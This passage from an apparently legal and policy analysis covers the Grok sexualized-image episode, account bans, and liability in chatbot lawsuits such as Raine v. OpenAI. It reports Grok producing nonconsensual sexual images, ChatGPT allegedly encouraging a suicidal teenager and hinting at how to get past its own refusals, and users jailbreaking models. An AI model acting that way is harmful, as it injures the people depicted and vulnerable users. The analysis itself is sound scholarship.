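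Several groups estimated how many of these images were sexual. Conger and colleagues published their own estimate in the New York Times, along with one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* repeats the Center's figures. AI Forensics published a third estimate in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

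| Who | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 images from January 1–7, sorted by two AI models and partly checked by hand | At least 41% were sexualized images of women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A random 20,000 images from December 29 to January 8 | 65% were sexualized, or about 3 million in all; 101 of the sampled images showed children, or about 23,000 in all |
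| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 images and 50,000 requests, published January 5 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger |

The estimates differ partly because they use different definitions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate included men and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, so Musk's bikini picture would count. Its total is therefore not a count of victims. But even the lowest estimate is very large, and many of the women hadn't agreed to the pictures. One wrote on January 5 that she had given no permission and wanted the picture deleted.

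X's first response was to threaten its users. On January 3, its safety team warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who upload it, including permanent suspension. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) noted that the team offered no apology and blamed those who wrote the prompts. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

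The threat was a poor deterrent. It covered only illegal content, and faking a picture of an adult in a bikini isn't illegal everywhere. Users could also see thousands of others publicly making such requests, apparently without consequences, after the company's owner had shared similar pictures. X was slow to remove even the most serious material. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualized images of children in the sample were still accessible on January 15.

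X also had a poor enforcement record before Grok. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which Qiwei and colleagues reported nonconsensual sexual images to X. X removed none of the images within three weeks when the reports described them as nonconsensual, but removed images quickly when the reports complained of copyright infringement. A user who knew this had little reason to fear suspension.

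Within a week of the threat, X and xAI began to restrict the product:

- On January 8, they limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of images significantly, as Conger and colleagues report. The standalone app stayed open to everyone, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).
- On January 14, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. DW reported that it also blocked users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

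By then, several governments had issued warnings or bans, and California had opened an investigation that same day, according to the Associated Press's *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026). After the second change, Conger and colleagues found that Grok ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website still let users make sexual content in private.

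Fontana and colleagues then measured how well the restrictions worked. They collected about two million public conversations with Grok between February 19 and March 27, and analyzed some 50,000 in which it had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as suspect. After checks by human annotators, the researchers estimated that Grok had made a nonconsensual sexual image of a real person in about 1,500 conversations, or about 3% of those analyzed. This continued throughout the five weeks. About four in five of the targets appeared to be women, and nearly a quarter were private individuals.

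The 65% and 3% figures don't show that the share of abusive images fell, because Fontana and colleagues counted conversations rather than images, and only those involving images of real people who hadn't consented. Conger and colleagues did see a large drop in the total, but it came after X changed the product, not after it threatened users.

The restriction to subscribers may also have worked partly as a deterrent, because people who pay are easier to identify. No one can tell how many users stopped because they feared consequences and how many didn't want to pay. Public anger was also growing at the time, and some users may have lost interest. Fontana and colleagues also cite Lefkowitz (2026), who audited 43 incidents and argued that the paywall made money from the feature without dealing with the risk. The episode gives little support to the idea that a company can leave a product open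 and rely on its rules to prevent abuse.

### Moving to models that nobody can ban them from

Someone banned by one company can go to another. OpenAI says in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that the groups it catches may use different models for different stages of their work. In an October 2025 report with the same title, it described an operation, probably from Russia, that had returned after an earlier disruption. This time the group used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators.

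A banned user can also download a model and run it at home without an account. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell counted nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants made to imitate particular people, almost all of them women. China's covert influence operators have also adopted downloadable models. OpenAI noted in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that their strategy emphasizes Chinese models that they run themselves.

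The Grok episode suggests that most people don't switch to a downloaded model when a company bans them, so bans do more than move misuse to where nobody can see it. Tools for undressing people in photos existed long before December 2025, as did forums for trading the results. One of the largest, Mr. Deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok produced far more sexual images than that in nine days, although a video takes more work than an edited photo. Most of the people who asked Grok for such images had apparently not bothered to find and learn another tool, and many of them would probably stop if making the images became difficult again.

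A determined minority is harder to deter. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind AI-made intimate images, cites a January 2026 report by 404 Media about a Telegram channel whose members repeatedly jailbroke Grok. These people are likely to learn to run a model themselves if Grok stops working for them. Fontana and colleagues also describe a study by Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), which found that a new US regulation did not reduce activity on three forums where people make such images.

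Websites that distribute models can help limit misuse, even if the models' makers can't. Civitai, which hosts many image models, banned content depicting real people in May 2025, and 404 Media called this a major blow to the trade in fake pornography. The ban makes new copies harder to find but doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded.

A ban prevents some misuse and pushes some elsewhere. How much of each depends on how badly the user wants the result and how good the alternatives are. A bored teenager will probably give up, while a scam company with its own programmers can switch models in an afternoon, though it may get worse results.

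### The case for banning people anyway

Defenders of bans argue that bans make organized misuse more expensive and that investigations help others fight it. This argument doesn't depend on bans stopping determined offenders. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and publicly reported more than 40 networks, including scammers, hackers and covert propaganda campaigns. It also shares what it learns with other companies and the authorities when it considers this appropriate.

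OpenAI's June 2026 report gives some idea of the extra work that the threat of bans creates for an organized group. OpenAI had closed two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, both probably from China, that produced posts on American technology policy. The users had to use VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China. One group had also used ChatGPT to edit internal work reports that discussed how to avoid detection on Facebook. It planned to keep backup accounts and separate their activities so that the platform wouldn't connect them.

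These plans are evidence both for and against the idea that bans deter misuse. People who weren't worried about bans wouldn't spend time on backup accounts, so enforcement clearly made things harder for the two groups. But they treated it as a routine inconvenience and carried on. They also chose ChatGPT even though they could have run a Chinese model with no risk of a ban. OpenAI can't tell why, but if the groups thought ChatGPT was better, losing it would have hurt them at least a little.

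The campaigns failed, but the bans may have contributed little to their failure. OpenAI found that most of the posts got almost no response, and the groups had published them before losing their accounts.

The defenders can argue more strongly from what companies learn by investigating. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams, and to impersonate the police. WhatsApp provided the first lead, and OpenAI later shared more information with other companies and the authorities. If those companies act on it, the scammers may have to replace their messaging accounts and other services as well as their ChatGPT accounts. In the invented example, a free account was worth $5 because the user could open another in minutes. A gang that loses its accounts on several services in the same week, along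 with its contacts and half-finished conversations with victims, could lose thousands of times as much.

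## The defense that the injured user broke the rules

When a user or the user's family sues an AI company over an injury, the company may argue in its defense that the user's breach of its terms caused the injury, or at least that the user is partly to blame. OpenAI has made this argument about a 16-year-old who died by suicide. No court appears to have ruled on it yet, in his case or any other chatbot case. Judging by older cases about defective products, the argument should help a company against an adult who understood a danger and went ahead anyway, but much less against a child or someone in crisis.

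### What each side has to prove

Injured users can sue for negligence, for a defective product or for both. To prove negligence, they must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it didn't take reasonable care and that this caused them harm. In a product claim they usually needn't show that the company was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) covers the usual types of defect:

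- Manufacturing defect: the item differs from what its maker intended, like a bottle with a crack in it.
- Design defect: the design itself is too dangerous, for example because the maker could have chosen a safer one at a reasonable cost.
- Warning defect: the maker didn't warn of a danger that users were unlikely to recognize.

Courts disagree about whether software like ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a service, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product claims against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. But in *Social Media Cases* (2023), a Los Angeles Superior Court judge rejected product claims against social media companies and let the plaintiffs go ahead with negligence claims. Most of the suits against OpenAI are also in California, so that ruling could matter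 a good deal.

The company can defend against either kind of claim by showing that the user broke the rules. One defense is comparative fault, in which a jury divides the blame between the two sides and the judge reduces the damages by the user's share. In California, a user who is 90% to blame still gets 10% of the damages, while in Florida a user who is more than half to blame generally gets nothing.

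A company that proves the misuse defense pays nothing. Under California's standard jury instructions, it has to show that the misuse was so extraordinary that it couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, and that the misuse should therefore count as the only cause of the harm. If the company could reasonably have foreseen the misuse, the user's conduct can still reduce the damages, but it doesn't defeat the claim.

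A recent California statute may make companies rely more on these arguments. Since January 2026, AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and blame others, including the user.

### Why foreseeability decides most misuse cases

A maker has to design for what people will do with its product, including things it doesn't want them to do. For example, US courts have held since the 1960s that carmakers must take reasonable care to protect people in crashes, because some crashes are bound to happen even though no carmaker intends them.

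The Georgia Supreme Court applied this reasoning to an app in *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022). Snapchat had a filter that showed how fast a user was moving, and a driver who was allegedly using it at over 100 miles an hour hit another car. Snapchat had warned people not to use the app while driving. A lower court had held that the company owed no duty to design against intentional misuse. The Supreme Court reversed, because a maker's duty covers reasonably foreseeable risks, which can include deliberate misuse. It didn't decide whether Snapchat was negligent.

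An AI company that cites its rule against jailbreaking to show that a jailbreak was misuse will therefore struggle to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable, because the rule also suggests that the company expected people to try.

On its own, the rule is only modest evidence that the company expected the misuse. Companies list dozens of forbidden uses, and a lawyer may have copied some of them from a competitor. If courts treated every prohibition as an admission that the company expected the misuse, companies would also have a reason to write fewer of them. A company's safety measures give a jury stronger evidence. OpenAI scans conversations for signs of self-harm, trains its models to respond to them and pays outsiders to report certain safety flaws. These measures would make little sense if it didn't expect distressed users and jailbreaks.

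A company that knows people jailbreak chatbots could still argue that a particular injury was unforeseeable, because it can't foresee every strange thing someone might do with an answer. But courts generally ask only whether the company could have foreseen the general kind of harm. Suicide, violence and harm from bad medical advice seem fairly easy to foresee.

### When a user ignores a clear warning

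Companies have a better argument when the user knew about the danger. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose legal summaries US courts often follow, wrote in 1965 that a seller may assume people will read and heed a warning. On that view, a product that is safe when people follow the warning isn't defective. The Institute retreated from that position in 1998, when it wrote that a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design, so a maker that could cheaply remove a danger can't just warn people about it.

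Still, a warning can shift much of the blame to the user under the newer approach too. Injured experts may have an even harder time winning their claims. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer needn't warn trained professionals of a danger they should already know about. That rule might apply to a security researcher who was hurt by following a jailbroken model's instructions.

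A rule such as "Do not circumvent safeguards" prohibits conduct without warning users what could happen to them if they break it. A person can know the rule and have no idea that breaking it could put them in danger.

Suppose an adult asks a chatbot how to repair a microwave, which can give a fatal shock even when unplugged. The user follows the chatbot's answer and is badly hurt. A jury puts the damages at $100,000 and finds the company partly at fault. The table shows how the user's conduct might affect the award; the percentages are invented.

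| What happened before the injury | User's share of the blame | Award in California | Award in Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| The terms banned asking for electrical repair advice, but the user hadn't read them and the model answered at once | 10% | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| The model refused and explained the danger, so the user falsely claimed to be an electrician | 70% | $30,000 | $0 |
| The model refused, then suggested that it could answer an electrician, and the user claimed to be one | 40% | $60,000 | $60,000 |

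The user broke a rule in all three cases. How well the user understood the danger and whether the product helped them get past the warning should count most with the jury. A company that wants this defense should therefore work on what the model says when it refuses, rather than add another clause to the terms, which would help very little.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine was a high school student in California who began using ChatGPT for homework and later talked to it about his mental health. He died by suicide in April 2025, at 16. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their claims include wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

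The parents allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide, encouraged him and drew him away from people who could have helped. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that they blame OpenAI for putting engagement ahead of safety. In their complaint they call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. By calling the death predictable, they anticipate the argument that nobody could have foreseen it.

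They also rely on OpenAI's own monitoring. Fortune (2025) reported that, by their count, the company's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm. If that is right, OpenAI's software detected the danger while the conversations were still going on. But employees may not have known, because software can flag a message that no one reads.

OpenAI answered the complaint on November 25, 2025. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. The company said that the user had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

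The company also argued that any harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* lists three rules that OpenAI said he had broken:

- Users under 18 need a parent's permission.
- Nobody may use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.
- Nobody may bypass its safety measures.

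OpenAI also cited a term under which users agree not to treat the model's output as their only source of truth, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing disturbing and objected that OpenAI was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The parents allege that ChatGPT itself indicated what sort of explanation would get it to answer requests it might otherwise refuse. If they can prove that, the case is close to the one in the last row of the table, except that the user was a child in distress.

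A defendant in California can lose a defense by leaving it out of its answer, so lawyers tend to plead every one they can think of. OpenAI may never put the misuse argument to a jury. *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), which OpenAI published the same day, doesn't mention misuse or the company's terms. In it, OpenAI said that the complaint had quoted only parts of the chats and that the court needed "the full picture". OpenAI had filed the transcripts under seal, and it reported in December that the family wanted to keep only some of them secret.

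### What the three rules are worth

The rule about parental permission is probably the weakest of the three. A minor can usually cancel a contract, so OpenAI can't count on the agreement. It could still argue that he was careless, but California judges a child against a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience. Few 16-year-olds would think it dangerous to use a homework tool without asking. OpenAI would also have to show that this breach helped cause his death. Many parents would have let their child use the tool for homework, and the later conversations could have happened anyway. OpenAI added parental controls only after the suit was filed.

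At a US Senate hearing in September 2025, a mother testified that Character.AI had tried to force her into private arbitration because her son had accepted its terms at 15. That argument is about where a family may bring a claim, and it wouldn't show that the child was to blame for being hurt.

The self-harm rule forbids the behavior that makes a person in crisis vulnerable, though it may make sense against someone who uses ChatGPT to encourage others to hurt themselves. OpenAI also says that it has safeguards to help people, "especially teens, when conversations turn sensitive", so it can't easily tell a jury that the user was at fault for having such a conversation.

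The New Jersey Supreme Court considered a similar question in *Cowan v. Doering* (1988) and held that a hospital couldn't blame a patient for injuring herself when its duty was to prevent that. OpenAI could answer that it isn't a hospital and never took anyone into its care. That distinction is reasonable, but it concerns what the company owed its users, and the rule against self-harm doesn't strengthen it.

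The ban on bypassing safety measures is OpenAI's best rule for this defense, because it describes something the user did to the product. If he knew that ChatGPT was refusing for his own protection and worked around the refusal, a jury could assign him some fault. But the breach is unlikely to support the full misuse defense, since OpenAI plainly knew that users do this. How hard he had to try would also matter a lot. If a brief explanation was enough to get past the refusal, the jury may conclude that the safeguard was badly designed.

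The 100 referrals help both sides. OpenAI can say that ChatGPT repeatedly told him where to find help, which is much better evidence than a clause he may never have read. The parents can say that ChatGPT detected the danger more than 100 times and continued the conversation anyway. Referrals do little to protect a user if the chatbot also gives him what he asks for each time. How persuasive this is depends on what else ChatGPT told him, so the transcripts matter more than the number of referrals.

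The term about relying on output hardly applies to the case, because it concerns accuracy and the parents' main complaint isn't that ChatGPT got its facts wrong.

If OpenAI wins, it seems more likely to win on causation or duty than because a teenager broke its rules. California courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation. There are exceptions, for example when the defendant's negligence caused a mental illness that left the person unable to resist the impulse (*Tate v. Canonica*, 1960). On duty, the California Supreme Court held in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) that church counselors who weren't therapists had no duty to prevent the suicide of a man they were counseling. The parents can reply that the counselors hadn't designed and sold a product.

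### What has happened in the case since

The court has so far dealt mainly with how to organize the litigation. In January 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate *Raine* with other suits against OpenAI. OpenAI supported coordination, but Matthew Raine and one other plaintiff had objected. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated February 3, covers 12 cases. It paused them all and barred further challenges to the complaints until a new judge took over.

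Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the coordinated cases. In August he approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side and told them to work together "without undue disagreement or delay", according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In *Raine*, there is no public sign of a settlement, a trial date or a ruling on OpenAI's misuse defense.

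*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists four more private suits that were expected to join the group. The organization Tech Justice Law and its partners filed them in San Francisco on October 14. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026).

### Warnings that worked: *Walters v. OpenAI*

OpenAI has won one case partly because of its warnings to users. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, was accused of embezzling money. Walters sued for defamation, and in May 2025 a trial judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

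One of the judge's reasons was that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the summary as fact. ChatGPT had told him it couldn't open the link he provided, and OpenAI warned users on the screen and in its terms that the model could generate false information. Riehl had seen such warnings before. He soon established that the story was false and never published it. The judge also found that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, because the company had worked to reduce errors and had warned users about them. Walters admitted he had suffered no actual loss.

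The decision supports the view that a warning can protect a company if it reaches the right person at the right moment. But we can't learn much from it about misuse. The judge didn't decide that Riehl had broken a rule or that his conduct excused OpenAI, and Walters, the man who sued, hadn't used ChatGPT for the summary. The warnings also described the exact danger, that the answer might be false. OpenAI's rules against self-harm and bypassing safeguards gave a user in distress no comparable warning. Other courts also don't have to follow a Georgia trial judge's decision.

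### Other cases, decided and undecided

The Florida suit against Character.AI concerned a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of his mother's claims. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families, so no jury will decide how much the boy's own conduct mattered.

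In April 2026 another federal judge, Richard Seeborg, let a wrongful death suit proceed against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and himself. OpenAI wanted the case dismissed or paused because of similar suits in state court, but Seeborg found that those wouldn't settle every claim, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He didn't rule on misuse, which limits the decision's significance.

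In a case about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This foreseeability argument is more plausible when a user conceals a plan than when a user talks about it for months. But the woman suing OpenAI isn't the user who allegedly misused ChatGPT, so the company can't reduce her damages by attributing his conduct to her.

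A suit from October 2026 could test the terms more directly. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reported that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive. OpenAI's policies restrict the use of its models for medical advice without a professional, so it could argue that she broke them. If ChatGPT wrote the schedule when she simply asked, that argument would be weak. She wouldn't have bypassed anything, and OpenAI would be blaming her for accepting help its own product offered. Henderson and Lemley found that models readily gave such advice despite their makers' terms, which makes it even harder for a company to call the use unforeseeable.

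The misuse defense will matter least in the suits that states have brought. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight state attorneys general sued it on October 14. As Bernard and Hendrix explain, the eight mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they weren't. A state that proves deception generally needn't show that it caused a particular injury, so the jury may have no injured user whose fault it could weigh. Some of the complaints also point out how easily users can get around ChatGPT's guardrails. In these suits, evidence that teenagers kept getting past the safeguards would help the states.

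## Harm to other people: indemnities, liability caps and the laws that override them

A contract binds only the people who enter into it. If a man jailbreaks an image generator to fake a picture of his neighbor, she can sue the company that runs it. She never accepted the terms of service, so the company can't argue that she waived her claim, accepted a limit on damages or agreed to arbitration. It can argue that the man caused the harm, but that defense doesn't depend on the terms.

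The terms can still affect who ends up paying. If the neighbor wins, the company can demand its money back from the man. If he wants to sue the company himself, the terms may limit where he can do so and how much he can get.

### What the clauses do between company and user

Five kinds of clause matter most:

- An indemnity clause makes the user cover the company's losses when a third party brings a claim.
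- A liability cap limits what the company owes the user, however much the user has lost.
- A negligence waiver takes away the user's right to sue over the company's carelessness.
- An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. It often comes with a class-action waiver, which stops users from combining their claims in one suit.
- A forum clause chooses the court, usually one near the company.

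Under the indemnity, a user may owe the company an unlimited amount, while the liability cap means the company owes the user hardly anything. Class-action waivers protect the company further, because few people will pursue a $60 claim alone.

### Following $1 million

Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for an image generator, jailbreaks it and makes a fake photo of rats in a stranger's restaurant. The restaurant closes. Its owner, who has never used the product, sues the company that sells the generator and wins $1 million. The company also spends $200,000 on lawyers.

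The story is invented, but the cap is real. Adobe's terms for its Firefly image generator limited damages to $100 or the user's last three months of payments, whichever was greater, when Newman and Sawicki collected them in early 2025. The indemnity here is of the broadest kind, which covers damages and legal fees and which they found in most of the terms that had an indemnity at all. The money would move as follows:

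1. The company pays the restaurant owner $1 million. Neither clause reduces this.
2. The company demands $1.2 million from the subscriber under the indemnity.
3. The subscriber replies that the company had advertised its safeguards as secure and should share the loss. Even if a court agreed, three months' fees come to $60, so the cap would limit the subscriber's claim to $100.
4. The subscriber turns out to have $40,000. The company collects that and bears the rest.

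| Who made the fake photo | What the company recovers | What the company finally bears |
|---|---|---|
| A subscriber with $40,000 | $40,000 | $1,160,000 |
| A business with $2 million | $1,200,000 | Nothing |
| Someone the company can't identify | Nothing | $1,200,000 |

The subscriber's home insurance probably wouldn't help, because such policies usually exclude deliberate harm.

The company could recover some of the money even without an indemnity. In many US states, a defendant who pays more than its share of a judgment can recover the excess from the other wrongdoers. If the jury put 70% of the blame on the subscriber, the company could claim $700,000. So the indemnity mainly adds the company's own $300,000 share and its legal fees, and a court may not let the company pass on all of that. California courts, for example, expect very clear wording before they let a company shift the cost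 of its own active negligence to someone else.

If the company is insolvent and its creditors get ten cents on the dollar, the restaurant owner receives only $100,000 from it. Newman and Sawicki point out that a bankruptcy trustee, who has to raise as much money as possible for creditors, might feel obliged to sue former users under the indemnity. But all the creditors would share whatever the trustee recovered, so the owner would do better to sue the subscriber directly.

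The record industry sued people who shared music files in the 2000s, and one of them faced a $1.92 million verdict over 24 songs. Those people weren't paying the record companies a monthly fee, so a solvent AI company has more to lose by suing its subscribers, which is a reason to doubt that it would ruin them. If the company goes bankrupt, though, a trustee has no such reason to hold back.

### The terms of 86 products

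Newman and Sawicki's study, published as a working paper in August 2026, is the largest count of these clauses in AI products. They began with 101 products, drawn from the venture capital firm a16z's ranking of the 50 most visited AI websites and a law firm's list of products its clients wanted to track. One product shut down and 14 didn't fit the study, which left 86. Research assistants collected the terms between January and May 2025. At least two of them coded each set by hand, and the two professors then resolved any differences.

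| Clause | Products out of 86 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| User indemnifies the company | 75 | 87% |
| Negligence waiver | 73 | 85% |
| Cap or fixed sum for damages | 72 | 84% |
| Choice of court or place | 70 | 81% |
| Arbitration | 47 | 55% |
| Class-action waiver | 44 | 51% |

A footnote in the paper gives lower figures for the last two, 51% and 47%. By either count, these clauses are less common in AI products' terms than in the other online terms that Newman and Sawicki use for comparison, about two-thirds of which include each clause.

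The caps are low. The terms of twenty-four products limited damages to what the user had paid, which for a free account is nothing, and caps set as fixed sums ranged from $50 to $500. Most arbitration clauses left some disputes to the courts, commonly small claims and disputes over intellectual property. Some of the drafting is careless. The terms of Janitor AI, a chatbot service, referred disputes to the courts of a nonexistent "Netherlands County" in California.

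Newman and Sawicki looked for indemnities because they were interested in copyright, but most of the clauses cover much more than that. Of the 75 clauses, 64 applied when the user broke the terms, so a jailbreak that breached an anti-manipulation clause could trigger them. Sixty applied to use of the service generally. A user who innocently asks for a logo and gets one that infringes copyright may therefore owe the company as much as a user who meant to copy it. Only two companies promised to protect users in return, and only in certain circumstances.

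The study gives every product equal weight, so an obscure photo editor counts as much as ChatGPT. The terms are also almost two years old, and 88% of them let the company change them unilaterally. They are good evidence of what is normal in the industry, but a poor guide to what any one company's terms contain today.

#### Voiding the clauses, or fining companies for using them

Newman and Sawicki doubt that better disclosure would help, since so few people read terms. They want lawmakers to void some clauses, and they think Congress should probably void the broad indemnities. Lawmakers would have to void several clauses at once. If a state banned only class-action waivers, for example, a company could still rely on its liability cap and its negligence waiver.

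Newman and Sawicki also want penalties, because a void clause can still scare people. Since 1872, California has refused to enforce most bans on working for a competitor, yet employers kept putting them in contracts and workers kept believing them. Newman and Sawicki suggest fines or a presumption of liability, especially for companies that combine several one-sided clauses. Penalties make sense for clauses that a statute has clearly voided, but they would be harsher on a company whose clause was arguably valid until a judge struck it down.

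Fortnow and Kim go further in *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services*. They argue that until there are specific regulations for AI products, courts shouldn't enforce take-it-or-leave-it terms that change the default rules of tort and commercial law, partly because a company that expects to pay for injuries is likely to take more care. But their rule would apply to mild terms as well as harsh ones, and companies already have that incentive where the injured person is a stranger and the user has no money.

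### The victims' suits against xAI

A lawsuit over photos that Grok altered in the winter of 2025–26 shows how these rules apply to victims. One woman filed it as a proposed class action in San José on January 23, 2026. Her *Class Action Complaint* (2026) accuses xAI of running a chatbot that "humiliates and sexually exploits women and girls". The case now has four plaintiffs, all under pseudonyms. One says she posted a photo of herself fully clothed on X and found the next day that Grok had publicly posted a sexualized version, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026).

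The law firm Lieff Cabraser has brought another class action on behalf of minors. In *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis* (2026), the firm says that xAI knowingly designed and marketed the image generator and profited from it. According to a report quoted by Techdirt, a girl from Wyoming alleges in a suit that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a photo taken when she was 11. She also alleges that he chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other models.

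Musk says users are responsible. Gizmodo reported that when a supporter compared criticism of Grok to blaming a pen for what someone writes, Musk replied with the same threat that X's safety team made against users who generated illegal content. xAI has since sued one such user. But xAI can be liable even when a user is guilty, because two parties can be liable for the same harm. If the stepfather did choose Grok for its weak restrictions, that would count against both him and xAI.

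#### Who has to sue in Texas

xAI's terms, and those of its sister company X, have so far mattered mostly to where the victims can sue. X's terms used to send lawsuits to California. Since November 2024 they have sent them to Texas, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* (2024) explains, but to courts in the north of the state. X's headquarters are in Bastrop, near Austin, in a different federal district. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that this was "a form of judge shopping".

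On June 23, 2026, a New York judge enforced xAI's forum clause against Ashley St. Clair, who had sued there over images of herself. She had argued that the terms didn't apply because her claim had nothing to do with her own use of the platform, Fortune (2026) reported. Her point seems sensible, since she would have had the same complaint without an account, but a forum clause can be broad enough to cover disputes that have little to do with how the user behaved. According to PPC Land, she had conceded that she had seen the terms. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reported that in July the judge refused to delay the move to Texas while she asked an appeals court to stop it.

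The San José plaintiffs contested the point. xAI said the three who used X had each twice clicked "Got it" on a notice of new terms and had kept using their accounts. Their lawyers replied that xAI hadn't produced a screenshot of either sign-up screen or shown which plaintiff saw which. One plaintiff had joined in March 2009, when the terms didn't bind users to later versions. The fourth plaintiff was not alleged to be an X user. Her father had allegedly used Grok to alter images of her as a child.

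In late September the judge declined to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The judge who found Grok's notices too faint had also kept her case in San José, but she distinguished it from several cases in which judges had enforced similar clauses, including one where X had shown users a banner for a month. So a victim with an X account may have to sue in Texas, depending on what notice appeared on screen, even though the account had nothing to do with the harm. A victim without an account should be able to sue at home.

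The choice of court doesn't determine who wins. In February 2026 a Texas judge dismissed a proposed class action by a man whose photos someone had shared on X without permission, according to Law360's *Doe v. X Corp. et al*. A California judge appears to have sent the case to Texas under X's terms. The man lost because the photos didn't meet the requirements of the statute he relied on, so he might have lost in California too.

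No US court appears to have decided whether xAI must compensate the people in the images. In March, a Dutch court imposed daily fines on xAI over Grok's image generation (PPC Land). Virginia and Oregon sued the companies behind Grok in November, alleging that they misled consumers about its safeguards (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Neither state needs a user's permission to sue, so X's forum clause doesn't block their suits.

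### Laws that a company can't contract out of

#### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. As in an American product claim, the injured person doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), written for small Austrian software firms, explains that manufacturers can also be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates while they control the software.

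A company can't use its terms to limit or exclude this liability toward the injured person. A $100 cap or a negligence waiver therefore has no effect on such a claim, even if the injured person is a subscriber who accepted the terms.

The user's conduct still matters, but its effect depends on who was hurt. Suppose a user jailbreaks the AI model in a delivery robot, and the robot hits a pedestrian. If the robot was defective, its maker owes the pedestrian full compensation even though the user helped cause the accident. The maker can then try to recover some of the money from the user. If the robot hits the user instead, a court may reduce or refuse compensation, because the directive lets courts take the injured person's fault into account.

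A product is defective if it is less safe than people were entitled to expect, and courts consider how people would foreseeably use it. Jailbreaking a robot therefore doesn't prove that it was defective. A robot that ignores its collision sensors after a single odd sentence would probably fail the test, but one that does so only after weeks of expert effort might pass.

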